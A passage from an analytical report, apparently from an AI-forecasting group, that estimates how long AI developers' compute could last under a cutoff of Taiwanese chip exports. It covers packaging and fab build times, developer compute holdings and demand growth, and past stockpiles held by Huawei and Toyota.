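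AI dies made in Arizona still depend on packaging in Taiwan, so for now they would do little to offset a cutoff. According to I-Connect007, all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging plants were in Taiwan in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* noted that the Blackwell chips made in Arizona also had to go there for packaging.

If exports stopped, the wafers still in the Arizona factory, enough for at most about 2 million H100e, would be safe, and the factory could keep making more while its supplies lasted. It would in effect be building a die bank for the first packaging plant to open.

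### Packaging outside Taiwan

The nearest candidate is a plant that Amkor, an American packaging company, is building in Arizona. Work had only just begun in October 2025, and I-Connect007 expected the plant to start operating in 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a 10-year agreement to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) describes it as a framework for TSMC to buy these services from Amkor. The agreement did not open a packaging line, though it may make expansion more likely.

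The table lists TSMC's and Amkor's main projects outside Taiwan. Apart from the first row, all the opening dates are forecasts.

| Site | Product | State in late 2026 | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre wafers | Output still increasing | Open |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometre wafers | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third factory | Advanced wafers | Machines due in September 2027 | Not announced |
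| TSMC Arizona, fifth factory | Advanced wafers | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | Not announced |
| TSMC Japan, second factory | 3-nanometre wafers | In progress | 2028 |
| Amkor Arizona | Advanced packaging | In progress | 2027 or 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned | By 2029 |

The first packaging plants to open may be small compared with the capacity they would have to replace. If Amkor's plant could handle 10,000 packaging wafers a month, it could package about 150,000 B300s a month, or 9% of late-2026 shipments. If the first Arizona factory made only B300 dies, packaging its full output would take about 19,000 packaging wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 (13,000 to 16,000 a month).

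Other companies also have packaging processes. On TSMC's July call, an analyst asked about Intel's EMIB-T, which was attracting interest from chip designers. Wei welcomed it as a way to relieve the shortage and said he hoped it would succeed, which suggests it was not yet handling much of the packaging. Intel has plants outside Taiwan, so EMIB-T may become the most useful alternative in an export stop. But a designer has to design and test a new package before it can put dies and memory meant for CoWoS into an Intel one, so a developer in a crisis would benefit only if the designer had already done that work. The headline of AsiaAI.FYI's report also names UMC as a source of extra capacity, but UMC is Taiwanese, so an export stop could cut off much of that too.

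I-Connect007 notes that some Nvidia chips do not need CoWoS. Ordinary packaging plants could finish those. These chips would generally have slower memory than the main AI accelerators, and their dies would still have to come from a factory outside Taiwan. Chinese factories could keep making Huawei's AI chips, but American developers could not count on buying them.

If a cutoff began now, the supply continuing from elsewhere (R in the earlier formula) would be close to zero for leading accelerators, even though the Arizona factory is running. R would become large enough to count once Amkor or Intel could package Arizona's dies in volume.

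### How long replacement capacity takes to build

Building a new chip factory takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TSMC's Arizona project has been at the slow end. The company announced it in 2020 and planned to have the first factory in full production in 2024, but moved the target to 2025. Fortune attributes the delay to a shortage of workers who could install the machines and to disputes over safety and management. TSMC also delayed the planned opening of the second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

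Progress has been better since. On the October call, TSMC said that the second factory would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that its machines were due in the fourth quarter of 2026, so going from an empty building to production should take about nine months. The third factory's machines are due in September 2027, so at the same pace it could start production in mid-2028. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) found no public production date for the fifth factory.

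TSMC can build much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan and expects production there to start in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. This is probably the best guide to how fast an experienced company can build a factory when everything it needs is readily available.

After a cutoff, an emergency programme to build factories outside Taiwan could presumably get money and permits faster than a normal project, but experienced people and machines would be harder to find. About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, including many of the engineers who know how to bring a new factory up to full output. Chip equipment makers would face orders from many countries at once, and TSMC already described equipment as in tight supply on its October call.

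Wei gave longer times on TSMC's July call. He said that developing a process and bringing it to high-volume production takes more than five years, and that the company's next major process will take five to seven. Those figures include inventing the process, so they are too long for a copy of an existing factory. He also said that a chip designer needs about five years to move to a different manufacturer. Wei has an interest in discouraging such moves, but the steps he listed are real. The designer has to learn the other company's process, make test chips and then wait for capacity.

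Packaging lines are quicker to add. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. But TSMC achieved this growth in Taiwan, with trained staff and suppliers nearby. Amkor's new site in Arizona is due to open two to three years after the start of work.

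Packaging would thus determine when the first replacement accelerators appeared, and wafer production would limit their number. If Taiwan's chip supply were cut off in December 2026 and did not resume, Arizona's stockpiled dies could start being packaged into accelerators when Amkor's plant opened, one to two years later. Restoring the old volume would take about 85,000 logic wafers a month for AI alone, almost six times the rough estimate for Arizona's first factory. Factories outside Taiwan could give AI chips priority over phones and CPUs, and the second Arizona factory would help from late 2027. Even so, three to five years seems a reasonable estimate for full replacement, and the first chips from any new factory would take about another five months to fabricate and package.

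## Measurements of AI developers' compute use and its growth

Until replacement factories opened, developers would have to rely on the chips already in data centres. The five leading developers probably use a little under half of the world's running AI chips, and a large part of that capacity goes to research rather than to customers, so companies could move many chips to more urgent work. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly quadrupling their computing capacity each year, and at that pace even very large transfers would cover only a few months of growth.

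### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI). The estimates cover all the chips available to a developer for research, training and serving users, whoever owns them and whether or not they are always in use.

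The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix greatly affects the estimate. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and network power, so 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100e. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so the same power can run about 121,000 H100e.

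This method puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. A second method, which converts OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending into compute using typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from the first method and 506,000 from the second.

The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because its main source is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100e, so a total of more than 1 million is plausible.

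For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the calculation starts from the computing capacity the parent company owns. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which an estimated 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. If DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, they use 46% of the running capacity, or 1.58 million H100e. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

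| Developer | Main evidence | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, estimated share | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's memo | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, estimated share | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | Known data centres | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

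The ranges come from simulations that, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, draw each model's uncertain inputs at random many times. Each range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results. The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That was 38% of the 16 million H100e running if delivered chips took three months to go into operation, or just over half of the smaller total running if they took six.

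These figures are already old for such a fast-growing industry. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of those will go to DeepMind, but together they exceed all the compute it was using nine months earlier.

### Moving chips from other users

Josh You had similarly concluded in Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2026 that most AI computing probably didn't go to frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Computing also goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and systems for images, video, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements, use a lot too. Outside estimates in 2025 suggested that they used around half of Meta's GPUs.

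In a cutoff, frontier developers could try to take over some of these chips, which would extend their work without new supply. How far depends on the share they already have. Josh You's May post pointed to roughly fourfold growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which would give them about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the 40 to 45 million now running. If the other three developers have kept their combined 20%, the five now have about 47%.

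If the five leading developers took every other AI chip in the world, their capacity would slightly more than double, enough for about six and a half months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. If they took a quarter of the other users' chips, they would gain only about two months, and the other users would lose about 5.6 million H100e, nearly as much as all five developers had at the end of 2025. Transfers on this scale would seriously harm other users and extend the growth trend only briefly.

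They look more useful to a developer that only wants to replace failed chips or get through a few weeks of peak demand, because it would need far fewer of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also been raising their share of the world's computing without a cutoff, so the trend already includes part of this reserve. In an illustration from the May post, two developers with 20% of the world's computing grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. They can do this by taking most of the new chips while deliveries continue, but after a cutoff they could gain share only if somebody else gave up chips already in use.

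### Contracts and ownership

Cloud contracts for AI chips typically last five years, so a cloud company can't easily replace one customer with another. But a developer can pay the current user to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's own AI developer had been using both. Epoch AI puts the price at $1.25 billion a month. A year at that price would be more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

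Such deals can also end quickly. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's share-sale filing, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. In a long cutoff, SpaceX might want its chips back for SpaceXAI, and Anthropic's other commitments might not replace them. Those commitments total about $895 billion, but only about $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest depends on data centres and chips that don't exist yet.

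Companies that own their chips can reallocate them more freely. Google could move TPUs from advertising to DeepMind on its own, but taking them from cloud customers would be harder. Anthropic would have to persuade Google, Amazon and Microsoft to give it more capacity. It was already struggling to get enough from them in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Begeek's *Anthropic dépense des sommes colossales, mais manque toujours de puissance de calcul* (2026) adds that all three are becoming its competitors. A cutoff could therefore leave one frontier developer short of chips even if the industry as a whole seemed to have enough.

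### Research, training runs and services

A developer can also move chips between its own uses. Longterm Wiki, summarising an Epoch AI analysis, puts OpenAI's 2024 computing costs at about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2 billion for inference (running finished models for users). In 2025 the split was roughly even, with about 900,000 H100 equivalents going to R&D.

The most recent evidence is for Anthropic, whose computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. The split may have changed since, because the company's computing costs rose by 77% in the third quarter.

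Besides the final training runs that produce released models, R&D computing includes testing ideas on smaller models, generating data and training models that are never released. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its R&D computing in 2024 for research and experiments, and found a similar pattern at other developers.

Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish more of this information. It estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its R&D computing in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures help show which research a developer might protect, but they don't give the size of a final training run.

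Developers use a large share of their chips for R&D, and during a cutoff they could move these chips to inference to meet growing demand for existing services. A developer that uses half its chips for inference could double its capacity for users by stopping all R&D, including the training of new models, and one that uses a third could triple it. If the compute that users need quadrupled each year, the first developer would run out of spare capacity after six months and the second after nine and a half.

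### Repeating a large training run

Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, is one of the few large models with a well-documented training run. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and 31 million GPU-hours. That many GPU-hours would take 80 days if all the chips ran throughout. In 2025 Meta trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it.

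Developers reveal much less about their newest models, so the size of a 2026 run can only be extrapolated. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 37 times as much as Llama 3 405B. That would take roughly 600,000 H100e running for 80 days, or 450,000 with fourfold growth and 750,000 with fivefold growth.

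Developers could repeat a run of this size many times on existing chips. Colossus 2 alone had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026. If OpenAI's capacity has quadrupled to about 7 million H100e, the run would use 9% of that capacity for less than three months. The table shows what would happen if OpenAI's capacity then stopped growing but its largest run kept growing on trend.

| Time after the cutoff | Needed for an 80-day run, million H100e | Share of 7 million |
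|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 9% |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 39% |
| 24 months | 12 | 174% |

A run one year further along the trend would still be possible, but it would displace much other work. If half of OpenAI's chips do R&D and experiments need half of those, the largest run that takes no chips from other work would use about 1.75 million H100e. Runs on the trend would exceed that size after eight or nine months, need all of the R&D chips after about 14 months, and need every chip OpenAI has after about 20. Smaller developers would reach these limits sooner.

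The size of individual data centres is a separate constraint. Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Developers who wanted to stay on trend would therefore have to spread a training run across several sites, even if chip deliveries continued normally.

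Developers could also train models for longer. One speaker in Epoch AI's discussion *AI in 2040* gives two reasons why training runs are unlikely to lengthen. A developer that starts later can use better algorithms and more chips, and companies want to release products quickly. In a cutoff, waiting would no longer bring more chips, so longer runs would make more sense. Extending a run from 80 to 160 days would double its compute, which matches about five and a half months of growth in run size. But the chips would be unavailable for other work for twice as long.

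### How fast demand is growing

Inference demand is harder to measure than capacity. One approach is to count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that global capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand about tenfold. They call the comparison difficult, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a shortage was close or had already begun.

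The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also grew, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their spending on computing has grown more slowly, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

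| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Tokens demanded | About 10 times a year |
| Tokens the world could serve | 3 to 4 times a year |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.5 times in about eight months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times a year |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times a year |

Past chip purchases would understate demand, because nobody can buy chips that don't exist. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and customers want 150,000. A year later it has 200,000 chips and customers want 450,000. Its recorded use doubled along with its supply of chips, while demand tripled.

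Months of cover measures how long a buffer could maintain current shipments. Those shipments are already too small to satisfy buyers, so the shortage would start from its present level.

Several signs suggest substantial unmet demand in late 2026. According to a November note by Nick Patience, a Futurum survey found that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices it described as significantly higher than in its long-term contracts. Its computing costs were 58% of its revenue that quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

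Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs starting in October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. These are probably Blackwell-generation GPUs, which typically cost $3.30 to $4 per GPU-hour on three-year contracts in August 2025. The contract terms may differ, but a threefold increase is hard to explain without a severe shortage.

Some of this demand would disappear in a cutoff, because many customers pay a fixed subscription and would use less if they had to pay the market price for every request. Anthropic's revenue growth had also begun to slow, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that the increase was smaller in dollars too. Demand may have been weakening, or Anthropic may not have had the chips to sell more. The Futurum survey makes it more likely that a lack of chips was at least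 part of the reason.

### Whether efficiency gains could replace new chips

Developers get more out of their chips every year, so better software might make up for missing deliveries. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same chips could do 13 times as much work after a year, the gain would equal more than two years of growth in computing capacity.

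This reply is largely right about keeping today's services running. If customers wanted only the same answers at the same quality, developers would need fewer and fewer chips to serve them. Efficiency gains would easily outweigh the loss of a few per cent of the chips to age. They would also reduce the compute needed to train another model as good as today's.

But the 13-fold figure probably overstates how much more work a fixed set of chips could do. It measures cost, which can also fall because newer chips are cheaper to run or because developers accept lower profit margins. Estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It cites earlier work that found an annual decline of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another.

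New hardware accounts for some of the improvement. Li's growth figures imply that each H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents over one year. Li's index takes account of memory and communication between chips, both of which improve with new chip models. Those improvements would stop if chip deliveries stopped.

The bigger problem is double counting, because trend growth already includes the usual efficiency gains. Suppose computing capacity normally grows 2.5-fold a year and work per unit of capacity grows fourfold.

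| Case | Capacity | Work per unit | Total work after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deliveries | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Cutoff, usual efficiency gains | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Cutoff, faster efficiency gains | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With the usual efficiency gains, developers would do four times as much work as before the cutoff, but only 40% of what they would have done with normal deliveries. The 40% stays the same whatever efficiency gain is assumed. If work per unit of compute grew 13-fold, for example, developers would do 13 times as much work as before the cutoff instead of 32.5 times. To stay on trend, they would need efficiency to improve 2.5 times as much as it would have anyway.

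Customers seem to want more AI as its cost falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs were falling sharply but usage was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Could a cutoff make efficiency improve faster? Developers would have a stronger reason to save computing, and engineers who would have been bringing new data centres into service could work on it. But researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

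software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D computing stays flat for a year in which it would have quadrupled, progress at the end of that year runs at 4^−0.45, or 54%, of the pace it would have reached. Making up the difference would take about three times as much research labour. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli's broader point that labour and experiments limit each other doesn't depend on them.

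AI agents could supply some of the extra labour, but they run on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A developer that moved chips from research to services would therefore have less computing power for experiments and for the agents that help design them, which would slow its efficiency gains.

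Moving users to smaller models might work faster. If customers moved half of their work to models that need a tenth of the computing, total computing use would fall by 45%, enough to cover about five months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Developers could cause this shift within days by raising prices or restricting access to their largest models. Users would lose significant capability, though, since *The Price of Progress* attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to models that cost more to run.

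## What happened in earlier chip cutoffs and shortages

Several companies have had to rely on stored chips or materials, and their experience can help check estimates of how long stocks would last. The closest case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, which lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 and later built AI chips from stored dies and memory. In the other cases, supply shrank but did not stop.

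| Case | Stock at the start | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phones, from September 2020 | About half a year of its newest phone chip | 3% of the world phone chip market after one year, zero after two |
| Huawei base stations, from September 2020 | Over 2 million chips, enough for at least 15 months | Not known |
| Huawei AI chips, from 2024 | About 2.9 million dies, with up to 13 million HBM stacks in China | Analysts expected memory to limit output by the end of 2025 |
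| Toyota, 2021 | Two to six months of chips | Large cuts after about ten months |
| Asian chip factories, 2026 | Roughly two to six months of helium | No measurable fall |

### Huawei's phones and base stations

The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, which meant American suppliers needed permission to sell to it. On 15 May 2020 the government extended the rule to foreign chipmakers that used American equipment, including TSMC, which made nearly all the chips Huawei designed. TSMC could keep delivering existing orders for 120 days, until mid-September.

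Huawei had started stockpiling well before then. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020) valued its stock of chips and other components at 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion) in 2019, up 73.4% in a year when revenue grew 19.1%. If the stock had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been worth about 115 billion yuan. The extra 52 billion yuan or so ($7 billion) is a rough estimate of how much Huawei had set aside before the rule on TSMC existed.

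In September 2020 a telecom expert estimated that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 processors for its new Mate 40 phone, enough for half a year. Richardson, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, pointed out that the estimate assumed Huawei also had every other part of the phone. According to a Counterpoint analysis cited by Fortune (2020) in October, the stockpile might run out by March or April 2021.

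The phone chips lasted longer than that. According to SiliconANGLE (2022), Counterpoint found that Huawei's own chips still had 3% of the world smartphone chip market in the third quarter of 2021. Their share reached zero a year later, two years after the cutoff. The stock most likely lasted longer because Huawei was selling far fewer phones and so used fewer chips each month.

"How long the stock lasted" can therefore mean the time until a company first fails to meet demand (its time to survive) or the time until it uses its last chips. Huawei probably first failed to meet demand for its phones within months, but it used its last phone chips much later. An AI company could likewise still have spare accelerators two years into a cutoff only because it had been installing very few.

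Stockpiling was also expensive. Fortune (2021) reported that the rush to buy chips cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion. Caixin's analysts had warned that phone chips could go out of date before Huawei used them.

Base stations, which connect phones to the mobile network, suited stockpiling better because operators replace them less often. TSMC began raising output of Huawei's main base-station chip in late 2019 and shipped more than 2 million before the deadline, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). That was enough to supply Chinese operators through at least 2021. There seems to be no public record of when these chips ran out. Huawei also bought programmable chips for its base stations, mostly from American companies, but did not disclose how many it had stored. A shortage of them could have stopped production even if Huawei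 still had plenty of the main chip.

Huawei's servers are a poor test because their supply may never have stopped completely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei had data-centre processors made at TSMC despite the controls (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis).

### Huawei's stored AI dies and memory

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators. The 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two. Most of the dies in the die bank came from TSMC, which made them for companies that turned out to be fronts for Huawei. So the bank dates from after the 2020 cutoff and was possible only because some dies still got through the cutoff.

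Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. The analyst Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million, according to 3dtested. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a lower figure. It cites government officials who say that TSMC made "more than 2 million", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That is a minimum, so it does not contradict the higher estimates, and 2.9 million seems a reasonable figure to use. It would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

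Samsung supplied most of the memory. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in that month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

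On paper, the stocks of dies and memory almost matched, with dies slightly scarcer. Yet Patel and colleagues expected memory to limit production by the end of 2025, and the TSMC dies to run out within nine months of September 2025. Their shipment figures allow a rough check. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The table counts all the 2024 chips as 910Bs and assumes that a 910B needs half as much memory as a 910C.

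| | Dies, million | HBM stacks, million |
|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Used in 2024 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Used in 2025 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Left at the end of 2025 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Cover at the 2025 pace | 8 months | 11 months |

The result for dies fits the forecast fairly well. The die bank would run out in the summer of 2026, or later if some of the chips shipped in 2025 contained dies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The result for memory does not fit, because five million stacks should have been left when the shortage was due to begin. The mismatch may be partly because the 13 million stacks went to China as a whole, and other Chinese chip designers needed memory too.

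Even so, there were signs of a memory shortage. In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for more access to TSMC. Notebookcheck reports that the stockpiled HBM was running out quickly and that Huawei was said to be getting more by removing it from other products, which suppliers had packaged loosely so that it could be taken out.

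Memory became the bigger problem because Huawei could replace the dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that in 2025 SMIC could make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million. So the size of each stock was not a reliable way to tell which part would limit production.

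Huawei was more optimistic than this forecast. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would take 4.8 million stacks, which is more than CXMT could supply but less than the 5 million left over in the table. The same report implies that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' figure. If so, both stocks would have lasted longer.

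These are forecasts and plans from 2025. If the forecasts were right, both stockpiles were nearly empty by mid-2026, but no public count seems to confirm this.

### Toyota's chip reserve

Toyota is famous for keeping very little stock, but it changed its policy on chips after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 because it needed six months to get production outside Japan back to normal. It listed 500 parts that needed a secure supply and had suppliers store two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long each took to arrive after ordering. This account comes from Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, a Reuters article based on accounts from four people at Toyota and in the chip business. In February 2021, Toyota's finance chief gave a somewhat lower range, "one to four months of stocks as necessary" (The Japan Times, 2021).

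Parts makers such as Denso, chip traders, and chipmakers including Renesas and TSMC held most of these chips for Toyota. Toyota paid for the arrangement by giving back part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year. The location of such a reserve hardly matters in an ordinary shortage, but if Taiwan's exports stopped, Toyota could not get any chips stored in a TSMC warehouse there.

The shortage reached some of Toyota's suppliers by November 2020, when Harman, which makes car audio systems, began to run short of processors. By early 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had slowed or suspended some production. Toyota raised its output and its profit forecast instead.

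In August 2021, after smaller adjustments in July, Toyota announced that it would cut September's output by 40%, from a plan of just under 900,000 vehicles, according to DW's *Toyota cuts production amid chip shortage, COVID* (2021). It suspended 27 of its 28 assembly lines in Japan for various periods. Three weeks later, it cut another 70,000 vehicles from September's plan and 330,000 from October's, according to its *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021). This brought September's total cut to about 430,000 vehicles, nearly half the original plan.

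So Toyota held out for about ten months after Harman's first shortages, at least six months longer than its rivals. A reserve of two to six months could last that long because chips kept arriving. Suppose Toyota had four months of a chip in store and suppliers were still delivering 60% of what it needed. The formula for a partial cutoff, B / (F − R), gives 4 / (1 − 0.6), or ten months. If deliveries had stopped, the same reserve would have lasted four months.

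It is hard to say how much of the September cut was due to the reserve running out. Toyota cited both tighter chip supplies and Covid-19 outbreaks that had closed suppliers in Southeast Asia. Some of those suppliers may have made parts for which Toyota had no comparable reserve, and a shortage of a part such as a wiring harness could have stopped production even at a company with six months of chips in storage.

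### How a shortage uses up stocks

Most buyers had much smaller reserves than Toyota. In late 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked companies about their chip stocks. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, reported that the median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' supply in 2021. It warned that a factory with three to five days of chips might have to shut if a disruption abroad closed a chip plant for two or three weeks.

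These figures describe the worst cases, 160 components that buyers had named as the hardest to get, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Many were microcontrollers and other simple chips from older production lines, which cost little but can stop production of an expensive product when they run short. More than 150 companies answered the survey, but Knight notes in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that the stock figure comes from only 25 chip users.

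A moderate gap between supply and demand is enough to cause such a fall. The Commerce Department found that demand for these chips was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. If a company used 17% more chips than it received, its stock would shrink by 0.17 days' worth of deliveries each day. The stock would fall from 40 days' worth to 5 in about 206 days, or seven months, without any supplier failing.

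The AI industry entered December 2026 in a similar position. Nvidia's stock of finished goods, measured in days of sales, had fallen by more than half in the year to July. Stock figures from a calm year would overstate how long supplies would last in a cutoff that followed a long shortage.

### Helium and gas in the 2026 Gulf war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 cut off materials that chip factories use. Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped helium shipments already under way. Factories use helium to cool wafers during etching and other steps, and it has no affordable substitute. Taiwan looked especially exposed. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports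 from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

Many analysts expected trouble, including the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, who warned in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* of a "tsunami" that was still a thousand miles offshore. About 200 special helium containers were stuck near the strait, and moving and refilling them could take months.

In early April, TSMC had more than two months of helium, South Korea about four months, and Japan enough to last until early May, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). Firstpost cites a report that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth. A consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware thought chipmakers could store only about six weeks' worth. TSMC's best factories recover 80 to 90% of the helium they use.

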